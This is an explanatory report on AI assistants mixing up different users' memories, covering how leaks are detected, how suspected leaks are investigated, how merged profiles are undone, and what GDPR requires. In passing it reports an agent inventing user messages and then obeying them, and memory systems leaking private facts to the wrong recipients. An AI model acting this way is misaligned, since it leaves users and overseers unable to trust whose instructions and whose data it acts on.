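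Testers should therefore report how many planted leaks a judge misses and how many harmless texts it flags. Combining judges can reduce one error while increasing the other. For the gathered facts, Gupta and colleagues counted a fact as present only if both models found it, which reduces false alarms but misses more leaks. For messages, they accepted a finding by either model, which misses fewer leaks but raises more false alarms.

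The two models also agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 97.8% of cases and cost about a fourteenth as much. That makes them a good substitute for Gemini, but models can make the same mistakes, so the comparison with people is better evidence of accuracy.

### One leak in a million replies

Live traffic provides far more trials than any test, but it makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose one reply in a million contains another user's data, and a detector catches 99% of these leaks but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. In a million replies, it would raise about one correct alert and 1,000 false ones.

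A service that sends 100 million replies a day would get about 100,000 alerts for 100 leaks. At two minutes per alert, checking them would take more than 3,300 hours of work every day, and staff would read many private conversations to find a few leaks.

Catching the last 1% of leaks would barely change this. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in a million. A second detector with the same error rates could achieve that if it checked every alert and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. Two language models reading the same reply would probably share some mistakes. Checking whether the owner labels in the prompt match the requester is a very different kind of test, but it would miss a real leak if Ana's note were labeled as Ben's.

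A company can avoid most false alarms by keeping synthetic accounts in the live service, each containing a long random code, and searching all replies for those codes. A code that appears in someone else's reply is almost certainly a real leak. But with 1,000 such accounts among 100 million, 100 random leaks a day would involve a code only about once every 1,000 days. The method is much better at finding widespread faults. A fault that exposed 1.2% of accounts would expose about 12 of the 1,000 codes.

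Summary statistics can reveal other faults without anyone reading the memories. Binette, Baek and colleagues recommend tracking figures such as the average number of records per person and the proportion of people who share a name with someone else. In PatentsView, several of these figures jumped around 2021, when the matching software changed. A company that runs an assistant could investigate any sudden jump in the average profile's size, such as growth of a fifth.

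Growth in the service can hide such changes, so the researchers also tracked a fixed set of older records. In that set, the average number of records per person moved outside the range they had estimated to be correct, although the average for the full database mostly stayed within it. Totals can still miss some mix-ups. For example, they would all stay the same if the software swapped Ana's and Ben's profiles.

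### What current benchmarks leave out

HEAMS (Goel and colleagues, November 2026) lists requirements for a memory system and marks those that none of its ten benchmarks tests. The table shows some of these requirements, with results for the five systems that had a memory and no added privacy rules. The last two rows are not on the HEAMS list.

| Question | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant answer questions about past chats correctly? | yes | 51–73% on one benchmark, LongMemEval |
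| Does it reveal private facts to the wrong recipient? | yes | in 58–72% of tasks |
| Does it describe fully and accurately what it has stored? | yes | average score of 66–84% |
| Does it forget a fact on request? | yes | 0–47% of requests |
| Does it combine notes correctly? | no | |
| Does it ask before saving a fact, if the user requires this? | no | |
| Does it keep several users' memories apart? | no | |
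| Does it work correctly when many people use it at once? | no | |

Systems that remembered well could still leak private information. HippoRAG, which had the highest scores on a test of very long conversations, gave helpful answers in 94.8% of the privacy tasks but leaked information in 71.7% of them. Some of the low scores for forgetting reflect how the researchers connected the systems. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its ID, but the test didn't give the agent access to that function.

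HEAMS gives each test case a new, empty store and deletes it afterwards. This makes comparisons fair, but a product that mixed up all its customers could score the same as one that never did. Other popular benchmarks have a similar gap. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026) notes that the conversations in LoCoMo, LongMemEval and PersonaMem are either between two parties or centred on one user and one assistant.

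Newer benchmarks include several people, but according to *Beyond Dyadic Memory*, those that combine text with images or sound generally tell the system who each participant is, so they can't test whether it would have recognised them. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) introduces GroupAssistBench, which is closer to real use. It draws on group conversations with an assistant that people were already using, and deducts points for the kinds of memory mistakes those people complained about. Complaints are a good source of test cases, but they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

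## Confirming, undoing and reporting a mix-up

When a stranger's details appear in an assistant's reply, another user's data may have leaked, the model may have made the details up, or someone else may have been using the account. These causes look much alike on the screen, and several reported leaks have turned out not to be leaks.

### Leaks, inventions and a hijacked account

In January 2024, Chase Whiteside asked ChatGPT for clever names for colours and returned after a short break to find conversations he hadn't written. One contained usernames and passwords for a pharmacy's prescription portal, and others concerned an unpublished research proposal and a computer script. Ars Technica first reported this as a leak, then updated its article, *OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover* (2024), with OpenAI's explanation. Whiteside lives in Brooklyn, but someone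 had logged in to his account from Sri Lanka at about the time the conversations were created. OpenAI thought the account was part of a pool that outsiders use to give away free access, which would explain why the chats seemed to come from several unrelated people.

Whiteside doubted OpenAI's explanation because he had a nine-character password that he used elsewhere only for a Microsoft account. That is weak evidence, since a thief can steal a password without guessing it. But he couldn't check the explanation, because ChatGPT offered neither two-factor authentication nor a list of recent logins at the time. In a statement quoted in BGR's *Don't give ChatGPT your passwords* (2024), OpenAI said that Ars Technica had published before the AI company's fraud and security teams finished investigating.

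If OpenAI was right, its servers still made a false match, but by treating strangers as Whiteside rather than by mixing up two accounts. He could read what the strangers typed, and they could presumably read his chats. An assistant with persistent memory might also have saved facts about the strangers in his profile.

In May 2025, a security researcher told OpenAI they had received replies that seemed meant for other people. The replies were coherent and in several languages, and one was a detailed financial report on a Kazakh company. The researcher asked ChatGPT for the same report without web search. ChatGPT answered that it had no such figures, and the researcher took this as proof that the report came from another user's session.

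The researcher got only an automated reply and published a warning in July. OpenAI responded the next day. The researcher had been transcribing audio files close to the 1,500-second limit, and a fault had left some of the recordings empty. The model then received an empty request and started with a random piece of text, which shaped what followed. The Kazakh report supports this explanation. Most of its figures were round, such as 17,000,000, and those the researcher checked did not match public filings. The researcher withdrew the claim and apologised.

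In November 2025, a user of the programming tool Cursor asked for help with a web page's design and got an answer about YAML, an unrelated file format. The user, who reported this in the forum thread *Chat responses leaking other user's content?*, had just stopped the previous answer and resubmitted the request. The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 also began with cancelled requests, so it was reasonable to suspect a leak, but a model can also give an off-topic answer without one. The user had supplied the request's ID, and Cursor's staff promised to examine the logs, but the thread closed automatically 22 days after the last reply without anyone posting a finding.

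Some users have also suspected leaks from Claude, whose replies sometimes contained what looked like other people's prompts or internal Anthropic letters. *What Claude Saw Below* explains that ending a prompt with certain formatting marks, such as a row of hyphens, reliably triggered these replies. Claude seemed to treat the prompt as an unfinished document and continue it. The essay can't disprove a leak but calls it "vanishingly unlikely", and a trigger that depends on punctuation fits invented text better than a server fault.

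Claude can also invent messages from its own user. *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (Young) describes the programming agent writing an instruction, labelling it as a human message, and following it. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, considers this a different fault from ordinary hallucination. It involves no other user's data, but a memory writer could save the invented instruction as something the user had said.

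Real conversations can also reach strangers through shared links, like the Claude chats that turned up in Google searches. Some of those chats reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*).

### Evidence that can settle the question

The table shows what an investigator would expect to find in each case.

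| Evidence | Another user's data | Invention | Hijacked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request logs | The text came from another account's session or memory | The model wrote it with nobody else's data in the prompt | Somebody created the chats under this account |
| Login records | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | Logins from unfamiliar places or devices |
| Real records | Private details match a real person | Details are wrong or match nobody | Private details may match a real person |
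| The other person | Recognises the text from their own account | Nobody recognises it | May have typed it into the hijacked account |

Fluent, detailed text is poor evidence of a leak because a model is about as likely to produce it when making something up as when repeating someone's data. A private detail that matches a real record is much stronger evidence. For example, a random guess at a named customer's six-digit order number would be right only one time in a million.

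The detail has to be private, though. Ars Technica mentions that researchers got ChatGPT to reveal real email addresses and phone numbers from its training data. Such details would match a real person without having come from another user's session.

The assistant's own explanation should not count as evidence. A model normally can't see the server's logs, so if Ana asks whether a reply contained somebody else's data, it generates an answer without checking them. The 2025 researcher made a similar mistake by relying on ChatGPT's statement about what it knew.

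Users can help by saving the time, the request ID and a screenshot before deleting anything. They should not test a leaked password, because that would mean entering someone else's account. The company can instead ask the other person whether the password is real, without revealing who saw the text.

Logs that could settle a dispute contain users' conversations, so keeping them puts privacy at risk. Cursor, for example, asks people who report a bug for the ID of a request made with its privacy setting off. A company could reduce the risk by logging only which accounts' memories were added to each prompt, which would confirm many leaks without keeping the text.

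### Separating two people's memories

Once a company has confirmed a false match, it has to undo the effects as well as fix the cause. Suppose a service wrongly merged Ana's and Ben's profiles on 1 March and noticed on 21 March. It could undo the merger in six steps:

1. Stop the assistant from using or adding to the mixed profile, and keep a restricted copy for the investigation.
2. Find everything made from the profile, including notes, summaries, search indexes and cached answers.
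3. Return each original note to the person whose session produced it.
4. Delete every summary and index entry that drew on both people, and build new ones from the separated notes.
5. Record that Ana and Ben are different people, so that the matching software doesn't merge them again.
6. Tell both of them what happened.

The table shows how this would work for four entries.

| Entry | Provenance | What to do |
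|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | Ana's session in February | Return it to Ana |
| Has had a stomach ulcer | Ben's session on 4 March | Return it to Ben |
| Avoids penicillin and aspirin | Summary of both notes | Delete it and write two new summaries |
| Prefers morning appointments | None | Set it aside and ask |

Even a short mix-up can affect many summaries. If 5% of the notes in Ana's profile are Ben's and the software writes each summary from ten notes chosen at random, about 40% of the summaries will draw on at least one of Ben's notes (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

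The company's search in step 2 should cover notes that were changed or deleted while the profiles were merged, as well as surviving entries. Ben might have noticed that the assistant thought he was allergic to penicillin and corrected it. The correction would be true of him, but it could delete the only record of Ana's allergy.

If a note has no record of where it came from, the company has to guess whose it is, and Tepping's rule can set how confident it should be before assigning the note to someone. If revealing a note to the wrong person is ten times as bad as its owner losing it for now, the company should be at least 91% sure. For a note about a possible allergy, it would be safer to ask both people whether they have any allergies.

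If Ana and Ben shared a login, every note has the same account number, so step 3 won't work. The time, device and content may help, but the couple will probably have to sort out some of the notes themselves. Each of them may then see notes that belong to the other, so the company should get both people's agreement first.

Restoring a backup from before the merger is quicker but loses anything either person has saved since. OpenAI reported a similar difficulty on its status page after a fault in which ChatGPT users lost memories. It recovered some of them but warned that people who had created memories during the incident might still see gaps. A service could restore the backup first and then add later notes whose source is clear.

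The messages in step 6 should tell Ana which of her facts may have reached Ben, and tell Ben which of his may have reached her, without repeating either person's secrets to the other. They should also mention anything the assistant did with the mixed profile, such as sending an email or booking an appointment, because repairing the memory won't undo those actions.

### Why a deleted memory can come back

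Deleting a note may leave its contents elsewhere. The original chat may still exist, and a service that composes memories from past chats could create the note again. Summaries and cached answers may repeat it, and a search index may still hold its embedding. Restoring a backup could also bring the note back.

A service can prevent some of this by keeping a list of deleted entries and checking it after restoring a backup or rebuilding a summary. The list should contain identifiers, not the deleted facts, or it would become another copy of them. The list would not prevent the assistant from working out a deleted fact from what remains, as happened in Wang and Zhang's test.

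*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) notes that stored memories are still easier to correct than anything a model learned in training, because they usually sit in something like an ordinary database. If a company has also used a conversation to train a model, deleting the memory does not change the model. OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority that when a model gives false information about someone, the company tries to correct this with further training and, if that fails, stops the person's information from appearing in replies.

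### Duties to correct and report

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both the mistaken memory and the leak. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.
- Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs it. There are exceptions, including for data needed in a legal claim.
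- Article 33 requires a company to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.
- Article 34 requires the company to tell the affected people as well if the risk to them is likely to be high.

Under the GDPR, a breach can be accidental, and it can involve losing or altering data as well as disclosing it. Deleting the record of Ana's allergy during a mistaken merger might therefore count as a breach even if nobody else saw it. The company doesn't have to understand everything by the 72-hour reporting deadline, because it can send the regulator more information later.

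A memory can be inaccurate without any leak. In a hypothetical example from Loomba and Leong, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant concludes that the user is no longer allergic. They treat this as an accuracy problem under Article 5, and Article 16 gives the user a right to have the error corrected.

The California Consumer Privacy Act also gives people a right to correct their data. It counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so it can cover the assistant's conclusion about gluten as well as what the user typed. But someone like Ana's mother, who doesn't use the assistant, would have to learn that the note exists before asking for a correction.

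### Italy's fine and the court that annulled it

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, after an investigation that began with press reports of the March 2023 leak. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) shows that only €320,000 of the fine, about 2%, concerned the leak, for OpenAI's failure to report it to the Italian authority. Another €9 million was for failings over the legal basis for training, information for users and age checks, and €5.68 million was for not properly carrying out a public information campaign the authority had ordered.

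OpenAI had reported the breach to the Irish regulator on 23 March 2023, within 72 hours of learning of it, and included a count of potentially affected users in each EU country. It was about to open an Irish subsidiary, which it incorporated on 24 March. OpenAI said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish regulator would pass the report on. The Italian authority replied that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the breach, so the Irish regulator could not act for the other countries.

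The authority rated this violation as low in seriousness because only 440 Italian users were potentially affected, the data was ordinary, and OpenAI had fixed the fault quickly. The authority's reasoning about Article 34 is less convincing. OpenAI had emailed the users on 24 March, and in its charges the authority took this as an implicit admission that the risk was high. OpenAI said it had warned them voluntarily. If regulators treat a warning as an admission, companies may hesitate to warn people in doubtful cases.

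On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision because the Italian authority no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company deals mainly with the regulator of the EU country where it has its main or sole establishment. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that Italy should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

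The Italian authority had argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by that date. The court rejected this argument, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves if the company sets up an EU establishment before a final decision.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI should have reported the breach to Italy (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026). In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the remaining questions. The Italian authority had already sent Ireland a separate complaint that ChatGPT breached the accuracy rule by producing false information about people.

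The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment and lists no appeal. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has removed the decision from its website and describes the removal as temporary.

The ruling makes it clearer which regulator will handle a case about a cross-border leak if the company has a recognised EU establishment. A company without one may still have to report such a leak to the regulator of every EU country where it affects people, all within 72 hours. It would need to know quickly where those people live, which is harder if its memory store links data to the wrong users.
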